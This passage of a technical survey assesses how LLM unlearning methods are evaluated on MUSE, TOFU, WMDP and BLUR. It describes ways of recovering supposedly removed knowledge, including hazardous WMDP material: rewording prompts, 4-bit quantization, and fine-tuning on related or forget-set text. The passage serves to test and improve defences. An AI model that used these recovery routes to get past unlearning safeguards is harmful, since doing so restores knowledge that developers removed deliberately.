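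The retain score has also fallen to 0.0, so the model can no longer answer questions about articles it was supposed to remember. The zeros in the two forgetting columns are therefore the result of a broken model. Gradient ascent also has the PrivLeak closest to zero on News, so a broken model can come close to passing the privacy test too.

It is best to read the retain score first and to treat the retrained model's VerbMem and KnowMem as targets. A model that scores well below them has failed in a different way from one that scores above them. It also helps to compare how many points a model lost on the forget set and the retain set. The retrained model's KnowMem is 30.8 points below the original's on the forget set and only 0.2 points below it on the retain set. GA + GDR lost a similar amount on the forget set, 32.9 points, but it also lost 27.9 on the retain set. NPO + GDR lost 9.3 points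 on the forget set and 14.7 on the retain set, so it did more damage to the knowledge it should have kept.

A method can also do well on one forgetting score and poorly on another. NPO + GDR almost entirely stops the model from reciting the articles, but the model still answers questions about them nearly as well as before. GA + KLR moves the model 82% of the way to the retrained model's score on VerbMem, 44% on KnowMem and only 4% on PrivLeak, so testing recitation alone would make the unlearning look nearly complete. WHP comes closest to the retrained model on VerbMem, but it halves the retain score, and its forget texts are the easiest to identify.

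Small differences between scores mean little. The retrained model scores 33.1 on KnowMem for News, with a 95% confidence interval of 26.8 to 39.5, so GA + GDR's 31.0 is practically the same. These intervals reflect only the choice of questions and passages. Including the variation between unlearning runs would make them wider.

The scores in the table also depend on when Shi and colleagues stopped each run. They stopped after the first pass through the data that left the retain score below the retrained model's, or after ten passes if that never happened. On News, the original model's retain score starts only 0.2 points above the retrained model's, so almost any damage ends the run. Plain gradient ascent and NPO stopped after one pass, by which point the retain score was already zero. An earlier stop or a lower learning rate might have given a better compromise between forgetting and retention.

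### Starting models that have already lost ability

The retain score compares the unlearned model with an original model already damaged by the fine-tuning that precedes unlearning. Fan and colleagues followed the TOFU and MUSE-News procedures and ran IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a word limit, before and after this fine-tuning. IFEval accuracy dropped substantially under both procedures.

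MUSE cannot detect this loss of instruction-following. Its retain score is based on short answers about the retain set, which the fine-tuning taught the model to give, so the score can rise while the model gets worse at everything else. An evaluator who measures instruction-following only after unlearning may blame the method for damage that was already there. A method may also seem harmless only because the model had already lost the ability it could have damaged.

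Fan and colleagues concluded that general ability is not very informative on these benchmarks and ran their main experiments on WMDP, which needs no such preparation. An evaluator who wants to use MUSE can still limit the problem by running the general tests on the base and retrained models too. The gap between those two shows roughly how much preparation lowers general ability, and the gap between the retrained and unlearned models shows how much further unlearning lowers it. These comparisons don't establish whether knowledge added by fine-tuning is a fair test of forgetting.

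### Scores in late 2026

MUSE is still widely used, mostly with models of about seven billion parameters. Tiwary and colleagues tried smaller models and found that they performed too poorly on the benchmark to be worth unlearning. Newer methods get much closer to the retrained model on Books than the original eight did, but News remains difficult.

Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) give the most thorough comparison in *Forget What Comes Next*. A single checkpoint shows only one of the tradeoffs a method can reach between forgetting and utility, so they tried about 2,400 settings for seven methods across eight benchmarks and recorded the best utility at each level of forgetting. One of the seven was their own method, PINT, which trains the model so that its internal representations of forget-set text carry less information about the next token.

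Every method lost at least a third of its utility before it answered the News questions as poorly as the retrained model. On word-for-word reproduction, PINT kept 91% of its utility when it reached the retrained model's level, compared with 83% for gradient ascent and 68% for RMU. So gradient ascent can give a usable model with better settings, even though it scored 0.0 on VerbMem, KnowMem and the retain set in the original table. The results also suggest that facts are harder to unlearn selectively than wording, at least on News.

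One reason may be that the forget and retain sets are random samples of the same BBC articles, so they share much of their vocabulary. *GROM* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) found signs of this. Instead of training the model, its method calculates a single change to selected weights in about 20 seconds. The change lowers the probability of forget-set tokens, except those that are also common in the retain set. Removing this exception did the most harm on News and on the 5% TOFU set, where the two sets share the most words.

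With the exception in place, GROM's News scores are 15.7 for VerbMem, 24.0 for KnowMem and −3.8% for PrivLeak. The PrivLeak score is excellent, but the retain score is 26.4, less than half of the retrained model's 53.8 in the same experiment. *GROM* nevertheless ranks the method first by a combined score, which averages the retain score with a mean of the three forgetting results. Such a score can rank a broken model too highly. Gradient ascent's VerbMem, KnowMem and retain scores on News are all zero, yet its combined score is 46.6, above NPO's 40.7 and the original model's 40.5.

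On the MUSE Books corpus, recent methods differ in which criteria they fail. *RA²* (2026) aims to protect knowledge closely related to the forget set. *SAUL* (2026) introduces a method and reports its scores as averages over several runs.

| Model on Books | VerbMem | KnowMem | PrivLeak (%) | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
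| GROM | 2.4 | 36.9 | −0.2 | 65.6 |
| RA² | 12.9 | 26.3 | −58.2 | 56.6 |
| SAUL | 0.0 | 0.8 | −16.7 | 48.3 |

The figures in the original and retrained rows come from Shi and colleagues. GROM has the best overall balance, though it leaves a model that recites less than a retrained one and knows somewhat more. RA² nearly matches the retrained model on VerbMem and KnowMem, but its PrivLeak is no better than the original model's. It might satisfy a publisher who objects to copied passages, but not someone who wants to hide that their text was in the training data.

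*SAUL* claims the strongest overall forgetting among the methods it compares because it treats lower VerbMem and KnowMem scores as better. But scores this close to zero count as over-forgetting when compared with the retrained model's. *SAUL*'s retain score also varied by almost six points between runs, which is more than the difference between some competing methods in other papers.

Several recent papers have a weaker requirement for utility. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) requires VerbMem and KnowMem on News to be no higher than the retrained model's, but accepts any retain score above zero, so a model that kept a tenth of its knowledge would qualify. Its method does better on VerbMem than on KnowMem, perhaps because it unlearned from continuations of the articles, not questions about them. *Nullify* (2026) calls PrivLeak the most discriminating score on News and reports −5.2% for its own method, just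 outside the passing range. That method steers the model's activations without training it. A model can therefore have a PrivLeak near zero, or a high p-value on TOFU, even if nothing has been removed from it.

### What MUSE leaves out

Shi and colleagues list several things that MUSE does not test. For instance, someone might read the forgotten information from the model's activations, a data owner might want a formal guarantee, and companies may want a model to remain suitable for fine-tuning. A test of that suitability would measure whether the model can still learn a new task, and a model could pass it even if fine-tuning restored the forgotten articles.

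None of the six criteria tests whether fine-tuning brings the unlearned knowledge back. Every score is measured on the model as it is when unlearning ends, and the tests of scaling and repeated requests only add more unlearning. A model can therefore score well on MUSE even if the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed.

Batorski and colleagues give an example that needs no further training. They stored the weights of unlearned models at 4-bit precision, a common way to save memory that rounds each weight to one of a few values. With SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, this raised VerbMem from 2.3 to 38.7 on News and from 0.0 to 72.5 on Books. Rounding cannot teach a model the text of a novel, so the text must still have been in the weights. GROM's scores hardly rose, which is evidence in its favour but does not show that its unlearning would survive fine-tuning.

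Some researchers have started to add the fine-tuning test that MUSE lacks. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports VerbMem and KnowMem on News both after unlearning and after fine-tuning the unlearned model on a small part of the forget set.

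## How tests of a model's answers mislead

Fine-tuning is the most direct way to find knowledge that unlearning has only suppressed, but an evaluator can catch many false passes without any training. Asking for a written answer instead of a letter, rewording the question or storing the weights at lower precision often recovers the supposedly forgotten material. These checks take little effort, and there is little reason to run a fine-tuning test on a method that fails them.

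### Multiple choice and written answers

WMDP scores are usually multiple-choice accuracies, which do not show why a model picked the wrong letter. Fan and colleagues therefore tested their twelve methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct both by checking which letter the model chose and by letting it write an answer.

They graded the written answers with an entailment score, which is the share of questions on which the model's answer implies the reference answer. A second, smaller model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, checks each answer. If the reference is "The World Health Organization dates from 1948", the answer "The WHO began its work in 1948" would probably count, while "The WHO dates from the 1940s" would not. Unlike ROUGE, the score does not depend on shared words. It should be low on forget-set questions.

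| Method | Training aim on the forget set | Entailment score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 0.70 |
| NPO | make the text improbable | 0.02 |
| RMU | scramble the activations | 0.16 |
| TAR | as RMU, with protection against later training | 0.00 |
| ELM | answer like a novice in the subject | 0.38 |
| DPO | prefer a refusal to the answer | 0.24 |
| IDK+AP | reply "I don't know" | 0.07 |

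The original model scores only 0.70, so ELM, at 0.38, still gives more than half as many correct answers as the original. NPO and RMU have almost the same multiple-choice accuracy (28% and 27%), but their written answers differ a good deal. The scores depend on which model judges the answers, so Fan and colleagues repeated the grading with a larger inference model and with GPT-4o-mini. The scores changed by a few points (the original model's by eight with GPT-4o-mini), but the broad ranking stayed the same.

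### Over-forgetting as a false pass

NPO's 0.02 looks better partly because some of the model's output is garbled. On one question, the NPO and RMU models both chose the same wrong letter, but when answering in writing, the NPO model repeated the string "@nate" and the RMU model wrote a vague sentence fragment. Neither written answer implies the right one, so both lower the entailment score, regardless of what knowledge remains in the weights.

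Fan and colleagues then looked at the logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities for the next token. NPO had pushed the logits for A, B, C and D down to similarly low values, far below those of the malformed tokens that the model produced. The letter counted as the model's answer was therefore only the most likely of four unlikely tokens. RMU left the logits closer to the original model's but changed how the four letters ranked.

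Damage beyond the forget set is called over-forgetting, and a multiple-choice test of general ability can miss it. When Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, NPO scored 0.72 on MMLU and RMU scored 0.76. But on school mathematics problems that require a written solution, NPO scored 0.00 and RMU scored 0.90. A check for over-forgetting should therefore include unrelated tasks with written answers. Robust methods need this check too, since TAR's entailment score of zero came with a marked loss on such tasks.

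*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) has a language model rate each response from 0 to 5, both for whether it is intelligible and for whether it differs from the original answer. The first rating is meant to catch collapsed output like gradient ascent's. The second is included because NPO tends to move probability from the forgotten sentence to others with a similar meaning, which a test that looks only for the original sentence would miss. Cho and colleagues similarly found that forget quality depends on the choice of reference answers.

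### Changed wording, format and filler text

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested unlearned models as an outside user would, without changing their weights. They applied RMU and LLMU to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with Wikipedia articles on biology as the text to unlearn. LLMU is a form of gradient ascent that also keeps predictions on other text close to the original model's. They tested the models on questions from ten biology and medicine subjects in MMLU.

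They then changed the prompts in more than 40 ways. Some versions put filler text in Latin, English or Hindi before the question. Others translated the question, replaced technical terms with plain words or turned it into a poem. Seventeen versions put five solved questions from another subject, such as law or physics, before the real one. The table gives the accuracy with the original prompts and with the version that raised it most. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

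| Model and method | Accuracy | Accuracy when the model answered | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 7% → 26% | 47% → 54% | 16% → 48% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 10% → 30% | 39% → 31% | 25% → 96% |
| Llama, LLMU | 12% → 40% | 57% → 64% | 20% → 62% |
| Llama, RMU | 14% → 38% | 34% → 42% | 40% → 89% |

The initial accuracies are below the 25% that guessing would give, because the models often gave no valid answer. Accuracy about tripled in every row, but the gain is not equally strong evidence of retained knowledge in each. For Zephyr with RMU, the whole gain came from answering more often, and only 31% of its answers were right, not far above chance. Llama with LLMU answered about three times as many questions and got 64% of those right, close to the original model's 70%. This is good evidence that the model still had its knowledge of biology, though the questions a model answers may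 be the easier ones. Choosing the best of 40 versions also inflates the accuracy by a few points.

The paper's largest figure, a rise of 1,750%, should be read with the same care. Rewording the WMDP computer-security questions raised Llama's accuracy after LLMU from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still below chance. When the unlearned model did answer, it was right about as often as the original model, both before and after the rewording. An evaluator who had counted missing answers separately would have suspected suppression from the start. Later fine-tuning on ordinary web text restored nearly all the accuracy, which supports that reading.

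*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tests each forget-set question in several paraphrases written by language models and counts the fact as known if the unlearned model gets any version right. This raised measured accuracy by up to 43% after unlearning, but it also raised the original model's by 31%, so part of the increase comes from having more attempts. A model that guessed independently among four options would get at least one of ten versions right 94% of the time. An unlearned model's score is therefore only meaningful when compared with the retrained or original model's score under the same rule.

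*Cascade* (2026) uses a protocol that an evaluator could copy for harmless material. The evaluator asks each of the 400 questions in the 10% TOFU forget set in its original form, as a paraphrase, indirectly, with part of the answer as a clue, and as an explicit request to extract the fact. The last three types have three templates each, so there are 11 prompts per question and 4,400 answers per model.

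The format of the question also affects the result. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), unlearned models made many errors on the questions used for unlearning, but far fewer on differently phrased questions about the same claims. True/false questions showed more forgetting than multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank ones. However, error rates from different formats are not directly comparable, because guessing gives a 50% error rate on true/false questions and 75% on questions with four options. Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) that a verdict that changes with the format is unreliable.

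*Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports stable behaviour across the prompt variations tested. The method trains the model to give a specified refusal and restricts the weight changes to directions that matter little for retained material. A refusal that persists when the prompt is reworded is useful in practice, but the knowledge could still be suppressed rather than removed.

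### Forget and retain sets that are too easy to tell apart

Benchmarks typically test forgotten and retained material separately. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* that a method can do well on both tests by recognising questions about the forget set and spoiling those answers, without removing anything from the weights. They check for this by asking about a forgotten and a retained TOFU author in the same prompt.

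*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on this idea. One of its prompts asks what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised and then what Iorek Byrnison's kingdom is called. The second question is about Philip Pullman's *His Dark Materials*, which the model should still know. The score is the share of the original model's answer that reappears, in the same order, in the unlearned model's answer. In the TOFU results below, KLR is the same protection for the retain set as in MUSE, and SCRUB is an older method first developed for classifiers.

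| Method | Forget question (lower is better) | Retain question alone | Retain question in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| GA + KLR | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| NPO | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| NPO + KLR | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| SCRUB | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.28 |

Plain gradient ascent ranks last when the retain question is asked alone, but it overtakes NPO and SCRUB when questions are asked in pairs, mainly because its retain score was already low and had less room to fall. On the Harry Potter, WMDP and celebrity questions, pairing cut every method's retain score by at least half. Hu and colleagues conclude that simple methods do better on average than newer ones.

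Some of the drop may be unrelated to unlearning, because any model may word its answers differently or more briefly when it has to answer two questions at once. The published results do not include the original model's score on the pairs, so an evaluator who repeats the test should measure that first.

Another part of *BLUR* takes ordinary MMLU questions and replaces one wrong option with a term that is frequent in the forget set. A question about abstract algebra, for example, might include the name of a viral enzyme among its options. The knowledge being tested and the right answer stay the same, but RMU's accuracy fell from 61% to 50%, while the accuracies reported for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB moved by less than two points. Certain words evidently lower RMU's accuracy even when the question is about an unrelated subject.

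Real questions can mix knowledge a model should forget with knowledge it should keep. Hu and colleagues wrote 50 questions that compare Harry Potter with *The Lord of the Rings*, such as how the Weasley twins resemble Merry and Pippin. A language model graded the answers of models that had unlearned only Harry Potter. In more than 80% of cases, the answers scored below 3 out of 5 for correct information about *The Lord of the Rings*. It isn't obvious what a perfect answer would be, because the model is supposed to have forgotten half of the comparison.

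These results show that a method can change how a model responds to certain topics and words, which does not require erasing anything. They do not prove that the forgotten facts are still in the weights.

### Rounding the weights to fewer bits

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantizing a model's weights (storing them at lower precision) can undo unlearning. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, plus protection for the retain set, kept on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost, and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits.

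The simplest form of rounding replaces each weight w in a block with

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where N is the number of bits and Δ is the distance between neighbouring values. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8, and unlearning changes another weight from 0.230 to 0.238. With 4 bits, Δ is 0.1 and both versions of the weight become 0.2, so the change disappears. With 8 bits, Δ is 0.00625 and the two versions round to 0.23125 and 0.2375, so most of the change survives.

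Unlearning usually makes small changes to a model's weights because large ones damage the model. MUSE uses a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵, about a thirtieth of the rate used to train Llama-3-8B. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) likewise attributes unlearning's failure under 4-bit quantization to the size of the changes from gradient ascent and NPO, which are typically smaller than one quantization step.

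Fan and colleagues compared NPO and RMU on MUSE Books and WMDP. For MUSE Books, they measured forgetting with KnowMem and retained ability with KnowMem on the retain set. For WMDP, they used multiple-choice accuracy to measure forgetting and MMLU accuracy to measure retained ability.

| Method and benchmark | Forget score: full / 8-bit / 4-bit | Retained ability: full / 8-bit / 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
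| NPO, MUSE Books | 2.10 / 2.12 / 30.30 | 55.31 / 52.89 / 48.79 |
| RMU, MUSE Books | 24.44 / 24.06 / 8.16 | 59.55 / 55.80 / 25.84 |
| NPO, WMDP | 0.28 / 0.28 / 0.28 | 0.46 / 0.46 / 0.46 |
| RMU, WMDP | 0.27 / 0.27 / 0.26 | 0.60 / 0.59 / 0.56 |

The RMU model seems to forget more of the novels when quantized to 4 bits, but its retain score fell by more than half, so it had simply become worse at answering in general. The NPO model's forget score rose while its retain score fell, which general damage can't explain.

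Rounding normally makes a model recite less, so if an unlearned model recites much more after rounding, that is a strong sign of suppression. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) rounded the original and retrained MUSE models to 4 bits as controls. The original model's VerbMem and KnowMem fell by 6 to 12 points, and the retrained model's changed by at most 6 points in either direction. *Bits and Memories* (2026) found that rounding an ordinary model with 410 million parameters to 4 bits removed nearly three quarters of its word-for-word memorisation but less than half of its general capability.

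The controls also limit what can be concluded from NPO's score of 30.30. In the same experiment, the 4-bit retrained model scored 24.4 on KnowMem for Books and the 4-bit original scored 38.1. If those figures also apply to the NPO result, NPO's score rose largely because the model regained the ability to answer at all, and only the part above 24.4 is evidence that it remembers the novels. VerbMem gives clearer evidence, as in Batorski and colleagues' test of SimNPO on Books.

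The reason WMDP scores barely moved is less certain. Fan and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the benchmark and the unlearning objective, but they do not isolate a cause. One plausible explanation is that unlearning changed the weights more on WMDP than on Books. On WMDP, NPO left Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an MMLU accuracy of 46%, against the 65% that Doshi and Stickland measured for the original model. Weight changes that did that much harm would also be large enough to survive rounding. On Books, the model kept most of its retain score after NPO, which suggests smaller changes. It may also matter that models learned the MUSE material in fine-tuning and the WMDP material in pretraining. Testing these explanations would require measuring the weight changes on both benchmarks and comparing models whose weights changed by similar amounts.

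Researchers have since made unlearning more resistant to rounding. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) still finds large recovery at 4 bits for the usual versions of gradient ascent and NPO, but reduces it by training towards weights where small shifts have little effect. *KUDA* (2026), which alters the model's internal representations, reports no consistent recovery on MUSE or WMDP at 8 or 4 bits. Passing this check is weak evidence of removal, because a large weight change that merely blocks an answer will also survive rounding.

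### Testing the metrics themselves

These checks all compare one measurement with another, whereas *OpenUnlearning* tests metrics on its 60 models, whose knowledge is known from their training. Half were trained on facts about the authors in the 10% TOFU forget set, some through questions and answers and others through biographies or paraphrases. The other half were trained on similar text without those facts. A metric's AUC is the probability that it gives a higher score to a random model with the knowledge than to a random model without it, so a metric no better than chance gets 0.5.

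The next step uses about 400 unlearned models. For each metric, *OpenUnlearning* leaves out those that lost more than 20% of their utility and those that the metric still classifies as having the knowledge. It then rounds the apparent successes to 4 bits, or trains them on the forget set, and computes

$$Q = \min\left(\frac{\text{score before rounding}}{\text{score after rounding}},\, 1\right), \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{\text{gain of the retrained model}}{\text{gain of the unlearned model}},\, 1\right)$$

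where the gain is the rise in the score after the same training. If the unlearned model gains 0.30 and the retrained model 0.15, R is 0.5, which means the metric had declared success too early.

*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) applied almost the same procedure to a model that handles images and text. Each cell below gives the AUC, then Q, then R.

| Metric | Text model | Image-and-text model |
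|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 / 0.95 / 0.68 | not tested |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 / 0.92 / 0.43 | 0.81 / 1.00 / 0.99 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 / 0.93 / 0.48 | 0.87 / 0.99 / 0.96 |
| Min-K% | 0.93 / 0.48 / 0.57 | 0.82 / 0.96 / 0.56 |
| Classification accuracy | not tested | 0.60 / 0.98 / 0.93 |

Extraction strength, the best of the 12 metrics in *OpenUnlearning*, measures how little of an answer's opening a model needs before it completes the rest exactly. Min-K%, the membership test behind PrivLeak, is very good at separating text models that have the knowledge from those that don't, but rounding a model's weights easily changes the test's score. Classification accuracy hardly separates the image-and-text models, so a good score is weak evidence of whether the knowledge is there.

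The two studies got different results for the truth ratio and ROUGE, which do poorly under relearning for the text model and very well for the other model. R depends on the unlearned models as well as on the metric, because a metric looks robust if few of the models it passes still had the knowledge they were meant to unlearn. So a metric validated on one kind of model may not work on another.

Combined scores can mislead here, as they do on MUSE. Chen and colleagues average several metrics into a composite forget quality, which is 0.687 for the original model and 0.696 for the retrained model. Because this score barely distinguishes a model with the knowledge from one without it, it is of little use for ranking unlearned models. Gradient ascent also ranked first for robustness in their comparison, with 0.881, but its utility was 0.066. They note that the high robustness score may partly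 reflect an inability to answer.

### When a test of answers is enough

Tests of a model's answers need no extra training and usually no retrained model, so a developer can run them at every checkpoint and discard bad settings early. A failed test is also more conclusive than a passed one. If a model continues a page of a novel word for word, no further test is needed to show that unlearning failed. Hu and colleagues defend their benchmark on these grounds, but accept that such tests can catch common failures and cannot guarantee that unlearning has happened.

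A pass can also be enough. If a company only wants a model on its own servers to stop reciting a publisher's novels, and customers cannot fine-tune it, suppressing the text is sufficient. The company should still test the version it serves, at the precision it uses, with reworded, translated and mixed questions, because ordinary users will ask these even when they aren't trying to get around the unlearning. Suppression is no longer sufficient once other people can fine-tune the model.

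## Choosing the fine-tuning test: data, amount of training and search

An evaluator testing whether unlearning survives fine-tuning has to choose the training data, the amount of training and the settings. These choices can determine whether the unlearning appears to survive. In one comparison, a model unlearned with RMU still scored low on the forgotten subject after training on school mathematics, but its accuracy on that subject more than doubled after a shorter run on the forget set.

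### Three kinds of data

Fine-tuning on an unrelated task represents ordinary adaptation, such as a company training a downloaded model to sort customer reviews without trying to recover the forget set. This is the mildest test, but it covers what most users of a published model are likely to do.

Related text shares its subject, its people or its form with the forget set but does not answer the test questions. A Harry Potter fan site might adapt a model to its own articles without wanting to recover the novels. Someone else might have part of the forgotten material, or public information about it, and want the rest. In both cases the evaluator must make sure that the training text doesn't contain the answers. Retraining on T does this by testing the model on facts independent of those in the training text.

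Training on the forget set simulates fine-tuning by someone who already has the documents. A person who owns a novel seldom needs a model to recite it, so this test is more useful as a measurement of how fast the unlearned model learns the text compared with the retrained model. WMDP has no retrained model for this comparison, and its forget set consists of articles that may contain some of the answers to its questions. A higher score after training on these articles can therefore reflect both recovered knowledge and new learning.

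### Unrelated training and relearning compared

Fan and colleagues ran both the harshest and the mildest kind of test on twelve unlearning methods. In the harshest, relearning, they trained each unlearned model on the forget set for 100 steps, with four examples per step. In the mildest, unrelated fine-tuning, they trained it for 250 steps, with 32 examples per step, on one of three tasks: GSM8K, SST-2 (judging whether a film review is positive) or MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another). All runs used the same learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Relearning generally restored more of the forgotten knowledge, although it used 400 examples and unrelated fine-tuning used 8,000.

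They published exact figures for one model, Qwen2.5-14B, on which they compared NPO and RMU. The table gives accuracy on WMDP questions, where random guessing scores 25%.

| Training after unlearning | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 32% |
| GSM8K | 60% | 32% |
| SST-2 | 53% | 36% |
| MNLI | 70% | 35% |
| Forget set | 69% | 79% |

The unrelated tasks barely affected the RMU model, but relearning raised its accuracy by 47 points. The NPO model regained a good deal of accuracy in every case. RMU would therefore look better in a test that used only unrelated tasks, and NPO in one that used only the forget set. Some of NPO's resistance to relearning may be due to damage to the model, which could no longer solve any GSM8K problems after NPO.

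Fine-tuning on MNLI restored slightly more of the NPO model's accuracy than fine-tuning on the forget set did, so relearning the forget set is not always the harsher test. Results for NPO also vary by up to 17 points across the unrelated tasks, so a single task is a poor basis for judging an unlearning method. Robust accuracy addresses this by averaging over six tasks.

Results for the refusal methods, which Fan and colleagues tested only on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, also depended on the type of fine-tuning. DPO resisted unrelated fine-tuning better than the others, but it did not consistently do better under relearning.

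### Recovery from related text

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on text about the forgotten subject that leaves out the fact being tested. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small model, unlearn ten of TOFU's fictitious authors. They then picked one book by each author and trained the unlearned model on questions and answers that never mention that book.

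One of the authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, wrote *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. When the prompt gave *Promise by the Seine*, the original model answered *Le Petit Sultan* and the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After training on pairs that mention only *Promise by the Seine*, the unlearned model answered *Le Petit Sultan* again.

In another experiment, the forget set was Harry Potter material, including text from the novels, and the later training used parts of it without the words "Hermione" or "Granger". The unlearned model answered "Emily" when asked who campaigns for the rights of house-elves. After the training, it answered "Hermione Granger".

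In both experiments, fine-tuning brought back the missing title or name in more than 70% of cases after light unlearning, and less often after longer unlearning. On TOFU, the recovery rate also fell when fine-tuning went beyond 40 steps, so the longest run did not recover the most.

Hu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on text that anyone could write. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat until it had memorised an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, made it unlearn the excerpt, and then fine-tuned it on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione. GPT-4 had written these facts, which contained nothing from the excerpt. Given the first half of an 80-word passage, the fine-tuned model reproduced much more of the second half than it had just after unlearning, especially when the unlearning method was gradient ascent or NPO. The test used only 15 passages, all from the same excerpt.

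Hu and colleagues used an artificial example to show how the strength of the connection matters. They trained a model on lists of common first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" repeatedly appeared side by side. They continued unlearning until the model never produced the pair, then trained it on lists that broke off after "Anthony" and never contained "Mark". The table shows how often the model then wrote "Mark" after "Anthony", depending on how many times the pair had occurred in the original data.

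| Length of the later training | Pair occurred once | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Other training texts restored the pair less often. Lists of English women's names brought it back in 20% of cases, while gibberish and Japanese text ending in "Anthony" each did so in 9%. The rate without further training was zero, so even gibberish had some effect.

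### Shared topic or shared sentence structure

*BLUR* ranked training texts by how closely they related to the forgotten subject. For questions about Harry Potter, the closest text described Harry himself, the next covered wizards and magic in general, and the most distant was *lorem ipsum* filler text. Fine-tuning on closer text seemed to recover more of the forgotten knowledge. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) dispute this result and argue that recovery depends mainly on similar sentence structure.

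Yoon and colleagues first object that *BLUR* did not hold the amount of training constant. It scored each model after one pass through its text, so a longer text meant more training steps. The scores also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement could miss the peak. Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of steps, scored the model after each step and kept the highest result. Most of the advantage of texts closer to the forgotten material disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, training on *lorem ipsum* restored about as much performance as training on the passages about Harry.

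These runs lasted 4 to 30 steps, so topic might still matter in longer training. Keeping the highest score also favours texts whose results fluctuate.

Their main experiment separates topic from structure. They made Llama-2-7b-chat unlearn ten TOFU authors, then asked for an author's full name, given details such as the place and date of birth. One training set contained the other questions about the same authors. The other contained full-name questions about different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember. To measure how alike two texts look, they used

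$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other, and |s| is a text's length in characters. Turning "born in Seoul" into "born in Seville" takes four changes, and the longer phrase has 15 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 4/15, or 0.73. On average, the questions about the same authors had a similarity of 0.23 to the test questions, and the full-name questions about other authors had 0.45.

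| Training steps | Names recovered: same authors, other questions | Names recovered: other authors, same kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

With ten forgotten authors, each name changes the rate by about ten points, so the drop from 80% to 70% means little. The difference between the columns is much too large to be due to chance. A retrained model recovered no names from either training set, so the names must have come from the unlearned model's own weights. The pattern was the same for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. Unlike models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, models trained to refuse recovered almost completely within a few steps.

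Yoon and colleagues attribute the result to the wording of the TOFU answers, which repeat a few standard phrases. Unlearning made those phrases improbable but left the names largely intact. When the prompt included the answer up to the name, the unlearned model completed it correctly about 90% of the time without any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with other authors' names makes the standard phrases probable again, and the model then produces the forgotten name.

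To test this explanation, they repeated the unlearning with questions that GPT-4o had rephrased in many ways. Supplying the start of the answer soon stopped eliciting the rest. After 50 steps of this unlearning, later training on full-name questions no longer brought the names back.

They found a similar effect for knowledge from pretraining. They made Llama-2-7b unlearn Harry Potter trivia, then trained it on questions of the same form about other fictional worlds, such as the date of Frodo Baggins's birthday. Its answers to ten Harry Potter questions improved greatly, sometimes beyond the original model's level. Training on passages about Harry had little effect, although the passages fully or partly answered five of the ten questions. This comparison is less well controlled than the TOFU one because the passages were prose, so part of the gain from the trivia questions may come from practice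 at answering questions.

The study shows that training text can restore forgotten facts without sharing their topic, and that *BLUR*'s ranking partly reflected the number of steps. It provides weaker evidence that topic hardly matters. The TOFU questions about the same authors supplied the name and required a detail, while the test supplied details and required the name. Even the retrained model could not produce the name from the details, so a shared topic had little chance to help.

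The experiment with first names also suggests that similar form is not enough to restore forgotten text. Lists of women's names have much the same form as lists of the forgotten names, but they restored the pair in only 20% of cases, compared with 100% for lists ending in "Anthony". In the earlier TOFU experiment, the training text shared both topic and form with the test questions, so we can't tell which of the two brought back the missing titles. An evaluator should therefore vary topic and form separately, and include text that shares both.

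### How much training is enough

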